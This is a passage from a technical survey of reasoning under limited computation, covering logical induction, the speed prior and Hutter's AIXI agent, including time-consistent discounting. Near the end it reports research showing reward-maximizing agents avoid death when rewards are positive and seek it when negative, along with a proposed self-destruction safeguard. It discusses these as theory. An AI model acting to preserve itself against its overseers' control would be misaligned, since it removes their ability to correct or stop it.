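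M's forecasts are limit computable, but nobody knows how long the calculation has to run before its approximations are good, so an agent can't tell how close it has come. Mercier and colleagues contrast this with statistics, where scientists also rely on results that hold only in the limit, but often know the rate of convergence and can judge whether a thousand observations are enough. They consider a limit-computable prior useless in practice because it has no comparable guarantee for computing time.

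Designers can learn from proofs about M which guarantees to stop looking for, so Neth goes a little too far in concluding that an essentially incomputable method cannot guide human or artificial agents. But he is right about a finite reasoner's everyday decisions. Before quoting a price for the multiplication ticket, such a reasoner must decide whether the multiplication is worth doing, and a standard under which every calculation is already complete cannot help with that choice.

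## Reasoners that are not logically omniscient

Anyone who works out 97 times 103 on paper becomes more certain of the answer without observing anything new. The statistician I. J. Good discussed beliefs that change in this way in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), where he also proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, trace the problem of logical omniscience at least as far back as this book. Good later called probabilities that change through thinking alone "dynamic" and illustrated them with chess. A chess program has the whole position from the start, but its estimate of who will win changes as it searches further ahead.

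### Coherence with what one has worked out

In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), Ian Hacking replaced logical possibility with what is possible as far as the agent knows. Someone may know A, and know that A implies B, but not know B because they have never put the two together. Hacking still counts it as possible for that person that A is true and B is false. The probability axioms apply only to the logical relations the agent has noticed.

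Suppose an agent prices a ticket on "97 times 103 is 9,991" at 0.70 and a ticket on "97 times 103 is odd" at 0.50. It has not noticed that 9,991 is odd, so it considers all four combinations of true and false possible for the two statements.

| | Product is odd | Product is even |
|---|---|---|
| Product is 9,991 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Product is something else | 0.15 | 0.15 |

No set of bets at these prices loses in all four cases, so the agent is coherent by Hacking's standard. But a bookmaker who sees that 9,991 is odd can sell the agent the first ticket for 0.70 and buy the second from it for 0.50. The agent is then 0.20 down and gains only in the upper right-hand case, which cannot happen. Once the agent notices this, conditionalization removes that case and divides the other probabilities by 0.65. The first ticket's price falls to 0.54 and the second's rises to 0.77.

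Richard Pettigrew developed Hacking's idea in *Logical Ignorance and Logical Learning* (2021), which covers what an agent should believe at a given moment and how it should respond to learning a logical fact. The accuracy argument for the axioms adapts easily. If we score beliefs only in the cases that the agent has not ruled out, then for any set of beliefs that violates Hacking's coherence, some other set is closer to the truth in all of those cases. Pettigrew still holds that an ideal agent, with no limits on computation or storage, ought to be logically omniscient.

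An agent too lazy to work out any logical relations can set almost any betting prices and still be coherent by Hacking's standard. Pettigrew therefore needs a separate account of when logical ignorance is irrational.

### Old evidence

Learning logical facts may also explain how a known observation can support a new theory. Astronomers had known for decades that the point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory could explain. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity gives this figure, and physicists counted it as strong evidence for his theory. Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that a Bayesian seems unable to agree. If the observation E already has probability 1, then for any theory T

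P(T | E) = P(T and E) / P(E) = P(T)

and E gives T no support at all.

Daniel Garber replied in 1983 that physicists had learned the logical fact that T entails E, rather than E itself. An ordinary coherent agent would have been certain of that fact from the start. Garber added sentences of the form "A entails B" to the agent's language and, for the purposes of the probability axioms, treated each as a statement with no internal structure. He required only that if A and "A entails B" are both true, B is true. He proved that an agent can meet this requirement and still be unsure about all the entailments it has not checked. Learning one of them can then raise its belief in T.

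For example, suppose a physicist gives the new theory a probability of 0.10 and knows that it implies some definite figure for Mercury, but has not calculated it. If the theory is true, the figure must match the observed one. If it is false, suppose it has one chance in fifty of matching by luck. When the calculation gives 43 arcseconds, the theory's probability rises to

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 0.85

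The result depends mostly on the assumption about luck. Garber's theorem shows that discovering an entailment can raise belief in a theory, but not that it should.

Ellery Eells sorted the cases by when people learned the evidence and when they thought of the theory, and Garber's solution does not fit all of them. A scientist who designs a theory to explain E knows from the beginning that the theory entails E, so she cannot discover this later and raise the theory's probability. And once everyone has known about both E and the entailment for a century, neither changes anyone's beliefs, although physicists still cite Mercury's orbit as evidence for relativity. Garber's proposal better explains why belief in relativity rose in 1915 than why the orbit still supports it.

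### Why updating on theorems can go wrong

Garber's agent suggests a general method for reasoning about mathematics. One could start with a computable prior that covers all sentences but respects only propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "implies"), then conditionalize on each theorem as somebody proves it. No computable prior is coherent with all of arithmetic, but one might hope that each update would bring the beliefs closer to coherence.

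The multiplication example already gives a reason for doubt. The agent learned something true, that 9,991 is odd, and its belief in another truth fell from 0.70 to 0.54. *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, an online essay, shows that someone who chooses which theorems to reveal can repeat this effect without limit. The simplest version of the proof, which the essay credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, assumes that the prior gives no theorem probability zero:

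1. Take any sentence x with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Some theorem t of Peano arithmetic has a probability of at most 1/2 given x. Otherwise every theorem would be above 1/2 and every refutable sentence below it, and an algorithm could separate the two groups by calculating these probabilities. No algorithm can do that.
2. Because t is a theorem, "x implies t" is also a theorem. Reveal this one to the reasoner.
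3. Every case in which x is false survives the update. Of the cases in which x is true, only those in which t is also true survive, and they have at most half the weight. The odds on x therefore fall by at least half.
4. The updated beliefs come from a computable prior of the same kind, so the procedure can start again. Applying it to "not x" raises the odds on x.

If x starts at even odds, ten such theorems push its probability below 0.001, and theorems aimed at "not x" can then push it above 0.999. If Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes x, these swings can continue forever. Even if Peano arithmetic settles x, the reasoner can be badly wrong until it sees the proof. In the essay, a hostile teacher is less of a concern than a mathematician who misleads itself by searching for proofs in an unlucky order.

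Demski and Garrabrant attribute this problem to a lack of realizability. No hypothesis in a computable prior is consistent with everything arithmetic implies, so there is no correct hypothesis for more evidence to steadily favour. The reasoner resembles the one that kept switching between trusting two wrong experts while watching a fair coin.

*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a computable prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that avoids the endless swings. The prior models the order in which theorems arrive as well as their truth. It treats sentences as random draws, gives each sentence s some positive chance μ(s), and discards any draw that contradicts earlier ones by propositional logic. The reasoner updates on which sentence came next, not just on its truth. Until the announcements settle x, the next draw could always be x or its negation, so the probability of x stays between μ(x) and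 1 − μ(not x), whatever order a teacher chooses. The beliefs also converge, to a limit that depends only on which sentences the teacher eventually announces.

This protection is weak for most sentences. The chances μ(s) add up to 1, so no more than a hundred sentences can have a chance of 0.01 or more. A reader commenting on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* points out that for any such threshold, the probabilities of all but finitely many sentences can still move across almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

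### A market in sentences

In 2016, Garrabrant and his co-authors weakened the Dutch book requirement and looked for prices that could meet the weaker version, rather than conditionalizing on theorems.

On each day n, a market posts a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence of a formal language. A share in a sentence is a ticket on that sentence. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process issues theorems. For example, by day n it might have issued every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

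A trader is a method for choosing how many shares to buy and sell each day at the posted prices. It must compute its strategy for day n in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The number of shares it trades must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price never causes a sudden jump in its orders.

A trader's holdings on day n have one value for each assignment of true and false to the sentences that is consistent, by propositional logic alone, with the theorems issued so far. The trader exploits the market if the set of these values, taken over all days, is bounded below but not above. A logical inductor is a market that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

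Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the process issues the theorem on day 20, the trader has never risked more than 10 and gains 0.50 a day from then on, so it exploits the market. A single day at that price would not violate the criterion, which allows the market to lose money as long as no trader can make the losses grow without limit. A bettor's winnings from M are bounded in the same way.

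A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation. It buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, trading a number of shares of each equal to the difference in price. If the prices are 0.40 and 0.60, it buys 0.20 of a share for 0.08 and sells 0.20 of a share for 0.12. The two holdings cancel whether the sentence is true or false, so the trader keeps 0.04, the square of the price difference.

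Repeating this every day earns the sum of the squared gaps at no risk. In a logical inductor that sum must be finite, so the gap must approach zero. Solomonoff's theorem also bounds a sum of squares, but it gives an explicit bound and the logical induction criterion does not.

### How the algorithm finds prices

An algorithm that sets prices has to anticipate traders who react to those prices. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below 0.50. A trader could buy a share whenever the price is below 0.50 and sell one otherwise. It would trade at every price and win every time. But if a trader's orders vary continuously with the price, any switch from buying to selling must pass through a price at which it does neither.

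The algorithm uses this fact for many sentences at once. For any list of prices, one can define a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell. The rule then replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0. Because this rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only sentences that cost 1 and sells only sentences that cost 0, so it cannot gain, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

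A computer may be unable to find such a list exactly, so the algorithm tries one list of fractions after another until it finds one that limits the trader's possible gain on day n to at most 2⁻ⁿ. The trader's gains over all days then total at most 1.

This deals with one trader, but there are infinitely many. The algorithm makes copies of each trader, gives each copy a limit on its losses, and scales down any order that could exceed that limit. It then combines the copies into a single trader, with shrinking weights, and includes more of them each day. If any polynomial-time trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so the algorithm only needs to set prices that the combined trader can't exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the approach as Solomonoff-style, with traders in place of programs.

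The continuity requirement also excludes some bookmakers who could profit. For a series of sentences like the one about its own price, a logical inductor's prices approach 0.50. A bookmaker who could see whether each price was just above or just below 0.50 would still gain about 0.50 a share, but the criterion doesn't cover this bookmaker because its orders jump at 0.50. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the restriction as letting traders see prices only to finite precision. That is a reasonable limit on a trader, but it also makes the criterion easier for the market to satisfy.

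### What a logical inductor learns

The proof of each guarantee describes a trader who would profit if the guarantee failed. One guarantee is that the price of every sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 0.40 and rising above 0.60, a trader could buy at the lower price, sell at the higher one, and gain at least 0.20 each time. So whatever order the deductive process follows, prices cannot swing forever the way the probabilities of the mathematician who conditionalizes on theorems can.

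The limiting prices are also coherent. If the price of a theorem settled at 0.90, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy one share a day, gaining about 0.10 on each. Similar traders force the prices of refutable sentences to 0 and, when A and B are incompatible, make the price of "A or B" equal the sum of their prices. In the limit, the prices form a probability measure over all the consistent ways of settling every sentence that the axioms leave open.

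A much simpler method could also reach 1 on every theorem by pricing each sentence at 0 and raising the price to 1 when a proof appears. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore care more about the prices before proofs appear. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms do not prove this in general, and running it on the number n takes far more than n days. The sentence "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is still quick to write down. The inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n approaches 1, however long the proofs are. If that price were below 0.99 infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy one share, wait for the proof and collect the gain, never risking more than 1.

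The same holds for any series of theorems that an algorithm can write down in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the later ones.

Even if the inductor has no quick way to tell which of the three outputs is correct for a given n, its day-n prices for "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" eventually add up to nearly 1. Likewise, if no efficient method predicts certain remote digits of π, its price for "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.10 until it has time to calculate the digit.

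Good prices of this kind can look badly calibrated. For example, sentences might come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, with every sentence in a block true if a remote digit of π chosen for that block is even, and false if it is odd. A reasoner who cannot predict the digits should price each sentence at 0.50. But each block makes up about 90% of all the sentences up to its end, so the proportion of true sentences can swing widely while the average price stays at 0.50. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the average price matches this proportion in the long run if the proportion settles down. If it keeps swinging, as it can here, they guarantee only that the two come close again and again.

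### Dominance in the limit

If the axioms never refute a sentence, its price converges to a value above zero. Suppose a trader spends 0.50 on one share when the price falls to 0.50, 0.25 on another when it falls to 0.25, and so on. The trader never spends more than 1 in total. If the price converged to zero, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares, each of which might still pay 1, and would exploit the market.

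This property lets a logical inductor predict data as well as theorems. One adds symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on to the language, each standing for an unknown bit about which the axioms imply nothing. The limiting price of a string x is then the price of the sentence that the first bits are those of x. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for some positive constant C and every string x,

limiting price of x ≥ C · M(x)

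The total log loss of the limiting prices therefore exceeds M's by at most ln(1/C) on any sequence, so the limiting prices have the same guarantee as M against every computable predictor, but with a larger constant.

M does not dominate the limiting prices. The limiting prices assign positive probability to the set of sequences that encode a consistent set of answers to every question in the language of Peano arithmetic. M assigns this set probability zero, because no program, even one that flips coins, can print such a sequence with positive probability.

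For predicting bits, this is a smaller advance over Solomonoff induction than it may appear, because M_norm is also a limit-computable probability measure that dominates M. On any given day the inductor's prices are computable, so Putnam's argument still applies to them, and they can't have M's guarantee. The inductor's advantage is that it can also price mathematical sentences and learn patterns among them before anyone finds the proofs.

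### Dates, costs and doubtful limits

The guarantees do not specify when a logical inductor's prices become reliable. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after every price on day 23 is set to zero. The same is true of any change to finitely many days, so the criterion alone gives no reason to trust the prices on any particular day. They acknowledge that the properties hold only in the long run or in the limit, "with poor convergence bounds".

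The prices are also incoherent every day. Some incoherence is unavoidable because coherent prices for arithmetic are not computable, but the published algorithm is also incoherent in a very simple way. Each day it gives nonzero prices to only finitely many sentences, so a bookmaker can find a sentence and its negation that are both priced at 0, take both shares for free, and collect 1. If an efficient trader could keep finding such pairs, the inductor would eventually have to correct their prices, but by then the bookmaker could exploit longer sentences.

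Setting prices by trying lists of fractions takes an enormous amount of computation, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It also doesn't choose what to think about. An agent deciding whether to calculate a remote digit of π would get a price for the digit, but no advice on whether to compute a better one. Logical inductors satisfy the first 12 of the 17 requirements that Garrabrant and colleagues collect from earlier work. The requirements they fail include efficiency and deciding what to think about, and Garrabrant and colleagues say it is unclear whether they meet the one on old evidence.

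Other doubts concern the beliefs a logical inductor reaches in the limit. For each n, Peano arithmetic proves that no proof of n characters derives a contradiction, and a logical inductor becomes certain of every such sentence. But if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove the general statement that no contradiction exists, so the limiting price of that statement stays below 1. The limiting prices therefore violate Gaifman and Snir's condition, which requires certainty about a general statement if every instance is certain. Garrabrant and colleagues reply that no computable method can satisfy this condition and also be coherent in the limit. This is a good defence of the algorithm, but anyone who thinks an ideal reasoner should believe every true generalization will still find the limiting beliefs unsatisfactory.

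Some critics are also troubled that a market posting the limiting prices from the first day would fail the criterion, since an efficient trader could exploit it. This makes it harder to regard the limit as the ideal that the daily prices approximate. Defenders reply that a logical inductor comes to trust its later prices more than its present ones.

### The speed prior

A more direct way to limit computation is to keep Solomonoff's programs but give slow ones less weight. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a speed prior in 2002. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016), Daniel Filan, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter studied a version that divides each program's usual weight by its running time:

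S(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p) / t(p, x), over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. Making a program a thousand times slower reduces its weight about as much as making it ten bits longer.

The argument for dominance also limits the log loss of the speed prior, S. If a program of k bits prints the first n symbols of a sequence in t steps, S gives those symbols a probability of at least 2⁻ᵏ/t. The total log loss is therefore at most k ln 2 + ln t. For a 100-bit program and a million symbols, the limits are as follows.

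| Steps needed to print n symbols | Limit on loss under M | Limit on loss under the speed prior |
|---|---|---|
| n | 69 | 83 |
| n² | 69 | 97 |
| n³ | 69 | 111 |
| 2ⁿ | 69 | 693,216 |

Assigning probability one half to every symbol would give a total loss of 693,147, so the last limit is useless. For the faster programs, the extra loss over M grows only with the logarithm of n, and the average loss per symbol approaches zero. These limits apply at every length, unlike the guarantees for logical inductors. Filan, Leike and Hutter also showed that their version learns random sources if an algorithm can estimate the probabilities in polynomial time. For Schmidhuber's original prior, they proved this only for deterministic sequences and left the random case open.

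The speed prior is computable, because programs that need more than T steps contribute at most 1/T to the sum. Running every program for T steps therefore gives S(x) to within 1/T. But S(x) may be as small as roughly 2⁻ⁿ for a string of n symbols, so a useful forecast can require T to be exponential in n. It may be necessary to run as many as 2ᵀ programs, which makes the total time doubly exponential. Filan, Leike and Hutter proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can compute their prior.

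Dividing by running time makes the problem of missing probability worse. If the only hypothesis were a program that prints one zero per step, S would give n zeros a probability proportional to 1/n. It would then give another zero a probability of n/(n + 1) and lose the remaining 1/(n + 1), even though the program never stops printing. Normalizing the forecasts removes the sure loss that the missing probability would allow, and for the speed prior the normalized forecasts are still computable.

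The speed prior is a computable measure, the kind of predictor that Neth required, so by Putnam's argument there is a computable sequence that it fails to predict. However, a program that generates this sequence must carry out the speed prior's calculation, which takes so long that no polynomial-time program can print the sequence. An agent that had to act before that calculation finished would again have to bet on the result of a computation it had not completed.

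## How AIXI turns prediction into action

AIXI's actions affect what it observes next, whereas the predictors so far couldn't influence the data they were predicting, just as a forecast of rain doesn't affect the weather. AIXI therefore works out what would probably follow each action and takes the one with the highest expected reward.

### Actions, observations and rewards

AIXI and its environment take turns. At step t the agent takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, made up of an observation and a numerical reward rₜ. The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a robot whose actions move its motors and whose observations come from cameras and other sensors. The reward could come from a human supervisor or from a module that checks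 whether the robot has reached a goal.

An environment assigns a probability to each possible next percept, given the history and the latest action. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines that share two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape, and the environment reads them and writes percepts on the other. The environment must write each percept before it can read the next action, so percepts cannot depend on actions the agent has not yet taken.

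A program in Solomonoff's prior prints a sequence. A program in AIXI's prior reads actions and prints percepts, so it specifies what would happen under any course of action. Its weight depends on its length in the same way as before:

ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = sum of 2^(−length of q), over all minimal programs q that respond to a₁…aₘ with e₁…eₘ

Many methods for learning from rewards assume that the latest observation contains everything relevant and that the same situations recur. AIXI needs neither assumption because it uses the whole history. Hutter points out that no complete history occurs twice in an agent's lifetime.

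### Reading the formula

Suppose the agent is at step t and its lifetime ends at step m. AIXI chooses the action aₜ that maximizes

Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] · ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

Here Σ(eₜ) means "add up over every possible percept at step t", and max(aₜ₊₁) means "use the best action at step t + 1". It is easiest to read the formula from the inside out:

1. Take one possible future, with all its actions and percepts up to step m. The factor ξ is the total weight of the programs that reproduce the history so far and would also produce this future. Programs that conflict with the history contribute nothing.
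2. Multiply that weight by the rewards the agent would collect from now until step m.
3. Add up the results over the last percept, which the agent cannot choose, and then pick the best last action, which it can.
4. Do the same for the step before, and so on back to the present.

The sums and maximums alternate because the agent will see each percept before it chooses its next action, so its plan can depend on what happens. Dividing the weights by the weight of the history would turn them into conditional probabilities, but the history's weight is the same for every action, so skipping the division doesn't change the choice.

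After acting, the agent receives a real percept and repeats the calculation with a longer history. It needs no separate learning procedure, since each new percept rules out more programs. The formula describes ordinary planning in a known world if the true environment μ takes the place of ξ. Hutter obtained AIXI by replacing μ, which the agent does not know, with ξ.

### Why the agent experiments

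Suppose there are only two actions, a and b, and two environments, with weights 1/4 and 3/4. Action a always gives a reward of 0.5. Action b always gives a reward of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second.

With two steps left, taking a twice earns 1.0. If the agent takes b first, it has a 1/4 chance of receiving 1, after which it knows that b is good and takes it again, for a total of 2. It has a 3/4 chance of receiving 0, after which it switches to a and ends with 0.5. The expected total is 1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × 0.5 = 0.875, so the agent takes a. The table shows the expected totals for other horizons, assuming the agent chooses optimally after the first action.

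| Steps left | Take a now | Take b now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.125 |
| 5 | 2.625 | 2.75 |

With three steps left, the agent is indifferent to trying b. With four, it tries b, although b is still likely to give no reward. Trying b lowers expected reward by 0.25 on the first step, but it may reveal something the agent can use on every later step. With more than four steps left, postponing the experiment by one step always lowers the expected total reward by 0.125.

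If the good environment has weight p instead of 1/4, experimenting is worthwhile when more than 1/p − 1 steps remain. For a weight of 1/100, at least 100 steps must remain. How much AIXI explores therefore depends on its horizon and its prior.

An agent that maximized only its next reward would never try b. Hutter makes the same point with chess. If the only reward comes for winning, an agent that looks one move ahead has nothing to guide it until the last move. Even with rewards for capturing pieces, it would still play very badly.

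Designers often make agents explore by adding a bonus for novelty. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with AIXI, which explores only when it expects the information to increase its later rewards. AIXI stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment.

### What carries over from prediction

AIXI is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior, ξ. This is true by definition, because the formula selects the policy that maximizes this expected reward. An agent with a bad prior can also be Bayes-optimal, just as a coherent bettor can be badly wrong about a coin.

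Solomonoff's convergence theorem says more, and part of it carries over. Once the policy is fixed, the agent and the environment together form a random source of histories, and ξ predicts this source much as M predicts a sequence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* uses this to prove that for any policy the agent follows, its estimate of that policy's future reward converges to the true value with probability 1:

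1. Let w be the prior weight of the true environment μ. By dominance, ξ gives every sequence of percepts at least w times the probability that μ gives it.
2. The policy chooses actions with the same probabilities in both cases, so the same inequality holds for complete histories.
3. By the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, the two probability assignments merge strongly along the history that the agent produces.
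4. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent gives later rewards weights that add up to 1, the expected totals differ by no more than the largest gap between the two assignments' probabilities for any event. That gap approaches zero.

The condition is realizability again, which here means that some program can compute the true environment's probabilities.

The theorem covers only what happens under the agent's own policy. Suppose the agent in the two-action example always took a. Its predictions would be perfect from the start, but the environment in which b gives a reward of 1 would keep its weight of 1/4 forever, because both environments assign the same probability to everything the agent sees. An agent can therefore predict its own future correctly without ever learning that another policy is better.

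### Sure losses over time

Lewis's bookmaker exploited an agent that planned to change its prices in a way that conflicted with its present beliefs. An agent that acts could have a similar weakness if it predictably abandoned its plans. AIXI avoids this when its lifetime is fixed, because it updates a single prior by conditionalization and never changes the relative importance of rewards at different times.

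Conditionalization helps ensure that the action AIXI plans today for a future history h is still the best one when it reaches h. The plan's total expected reward includes the probability of h multiplied by the expected reward after h. When AIXI reaches h, it maximizes the expected reward after h. The probability of h is a fixed positive factor, so it doesn't change which action is best.

A sure loss is then impossible. If a series of trades left AIXI with less total reward than refusing them in every environment to which it gives weight, refusing would have a higher expected reward under ξ, so AIXI would refuse. Schemes that need infinitely many bets, like doubling the stake after each loss, also fail if the total possible reward is finite. An opponent who knows the true environment may still profit from AIXI, as from any coherent bettor.

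The way an agent weights future rewards can make it act badly. An agent with no fixed lifetime usually discounts, meaning that it multiplies future rewards by weights with a finite sum. Hutter also allows a sliding horizon, where the agent always looks a fixed number of steps ahead. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example where a sliding horizon fails. An agent can collect a single reward whenever it likes, and the reward grows from 1/2 at step 1 to 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on. The agent counts only the current reward and the next one, and since the next one is always larger, it keeps waiting and never collects.

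| Step | Collect now | Wait one step, then collect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 4/5 |

At step 1 the agent waits, intending to collect 2/3 at step 2. At step 2 it waits again, now intending to collect 3/4 at step 3. It keeps postponing in this way and never receives anything. An agent that multiplies the reward at step t by 0.9ᵗ assigns values of 0.45, 0.54, 0.547 and 0.525 to collecting at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4. It therefore plans to collect at step 3, and does so.

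People make similar reversals. Lattimore and Hutter note that many prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later would rather have $100 at once than $110 the next day. A trader could make money from an agent like this. Suppose the agent divides the value of a payment by 1 + 0.2 × the number of days until it arrives, and owns a claim to $100 in 30 days. That claim is worth $14.29 to it today, while $110 in 31 days is worth $15.28, so it will pay 50 cents to swap the first for the second. Thirty days later, $110 tomorrow is worth only $91.67 to it, so it will pay $5 to swap back to $100 today. The agent has paid $5.50 to end up with the claim it started with.

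Lattimore and Hutter prove exactly which discount rules avoid such reversals. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. Its plans are consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a constant c such that

d(k, t) = c · d(1, t) for every t from k onwards

If the condition holds, the later weights are the original ones rescaled, which doesn't change which plan is best. If it fails, the ratio between the weights of two future rewards changes at some point. The sizes of an earlier and a later reward can then be chosen so that the agent's preference between them reverses when the ratio changes.

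A fixed lifetime satisfies the condition because rewards before the end always count fully and later ones never count. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that if the weight depends only on how far away the reward is, the condition requires geometric discounting, in which each extra step of delay reduces the weight by the same factor. With a factor of 0.99 per step, 99% of the total weight lies within the next 459 steps. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* points out that for any such effective horizon, some task needs a longer one.

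The weights can instead depend on the step at which a reward arrives. If the reward at step t has weight 1/t², an agent at step 1,000 gives about half of its remaining weight to the next 1,000 steps, and at step 10,000 it gives about half to the next 10,000. The agent becomes more farsighted with age, but its plans remain consistent because the weight of each step never changes.

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) attributes time inconsistency to bad planning, because the agent wrongly predicts its later actions. An agent that knows its discount rule will change can plan for this by treating its later selves as other players in a game. Suppose that at step 1 it weights the rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 by 2, 1 and 2, but at step 2 it will weight the rewards at steps 2 and 3 by 3 and 1. At step 1 it can take a reward of 4, which is worth 2 × 4 = 8 to it,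 or continue and later choose between two reward sequences.

| Rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Value at step 1 | Value of what remains at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

Continuing looks best at step 1 because it could lead to a value of 9. But at step 2 the agent will choose the other sequence, which is worth only 5 by its present weights, so it should take the 4 now. Lattimore and Hutter prove that, under their assumptions, there is always a policy like this from which no later self has a reason to deviate. There may be more than one. In the example with the growing reward, one such policy collects 1/2 at step 1 and another collects 2/3 at step 2. They recommend using a consistent rule to avoid the problem, but also prove that small departures from consistency, such as rounding errors, cause only small losses.

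### When the percepts stop

Like M, ξ loses some probability to programs that stop producing output. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets this loss as AIXI's chance of dying. The agent chooses each action based on a history that ends in a percept, so if no percept arrives, it never acts again.

An agent that maximizes expected reward provably treats this kind of death exactly like being trapped forever in a state with zero reward. The one-line proof puts the trap in the environment and gives it the lost probability. This adds only terms multiplied by zero to the expected reward.

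This result requires counting each reward when the agent receives it. Taken literally, the formula above includes a future only if percepts continue until step m, so a program that gave a reward of 1 and then stopped producing percepts before step m would contribute nothing. Martin and colleagues instead weight each reward by the probability that the agent is still alive to receive it. The two versions agree for environments that lose no probability, but not for semimeasures.

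Nobody deliberately chose zero as the value of death, yet it means that adding the same number to every reward can change what the agent prefers. In an environment that never ends, the addition makes no difference, since every policy gains or loses the same amount. If death is possible, the added number affects only the steps on which the agent is alive. Suppose an agent has ten steps left and can either earn 0.3 on each step or die immediately. Living is worth 3, so the agent prefers it to dying, which is worth 0. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, living is worth −7 and the agent prefers to die, because dying is still worth 0.

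Martin and colleagues prove this for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. They suggest that designers might use negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable of doing so. They acknowledge that an agent seeking its own destruction would itself be dangerous.

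Even when all rewards are positive, shifting them by a constant can change the agent's choice if death is a risk rather than a certainty. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, action 1 safely gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards at step t have weight 1/2ᵗ. Always taking action 1 is worth 1, and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. Subtracting 0.6 from both rewards leaves 0.4 and 1.4. The safe policy is then worth 0.4 and the risky one about 0.47, so the agent prefers the risk, because survival, though still worth more than 0, has become less valuable relative to death.

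AIXI has to estimate its chance of dying, and it lowers that estimate as it survives. Suppose it gives equal weight to an environment with a 1% chance of death at every step and to the same environment without the risk. After it survives 500 steps, the odds are about 152 to 1 in favour of the safe one. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI's estimate of the chance of dying at the next step approaches zero as it continues to survive, even if the risk is real. They call this counterintuitive, since the agent can never observe the one event that would prove the danger. But the inference is reasonable given the evidence, because only about one agent in 152 would survive 500 steps in the dangerous environment.

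The growing confidence applies only to risks the agent has taken. In another of their examples, one action is always safe and the other is jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so its observations can't distinguish a world where jumping is fatal from one where it is harmless. It can come to expect to live forever without concluding that it could survive the fall.

### Goals other than reward

Wyeth and Hutter let the designer replace the sum of rewards with a utility function, which assigns a value to every possible history, including those that end. By their extension theorem for semimeasures, ξ and a policy determine one probability measure over these histories. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. The designer therefore decides how good or bad each death is, and adding a constant to every history's utility no longer changes what the agent does.

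Some utility functions have no optimal policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t, without discounting. Pressing at step 10 is worth 0.9 and pressing at step 100 is worth 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better, but never pressing is worth nothing. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which means that events far enough in the future can change the total only slightly. Discounted sums of bounded rewards meet this condition.

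*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* also describes two kinds of agent that seek knowledge instead of reward. One values surprise, measured by how improbable its percepts were under ξ, so it would gain one bit from every flip of a coin it already knew to be fair. The other values changes in its beliefs about the environment, so it would gain nothing from that coin.

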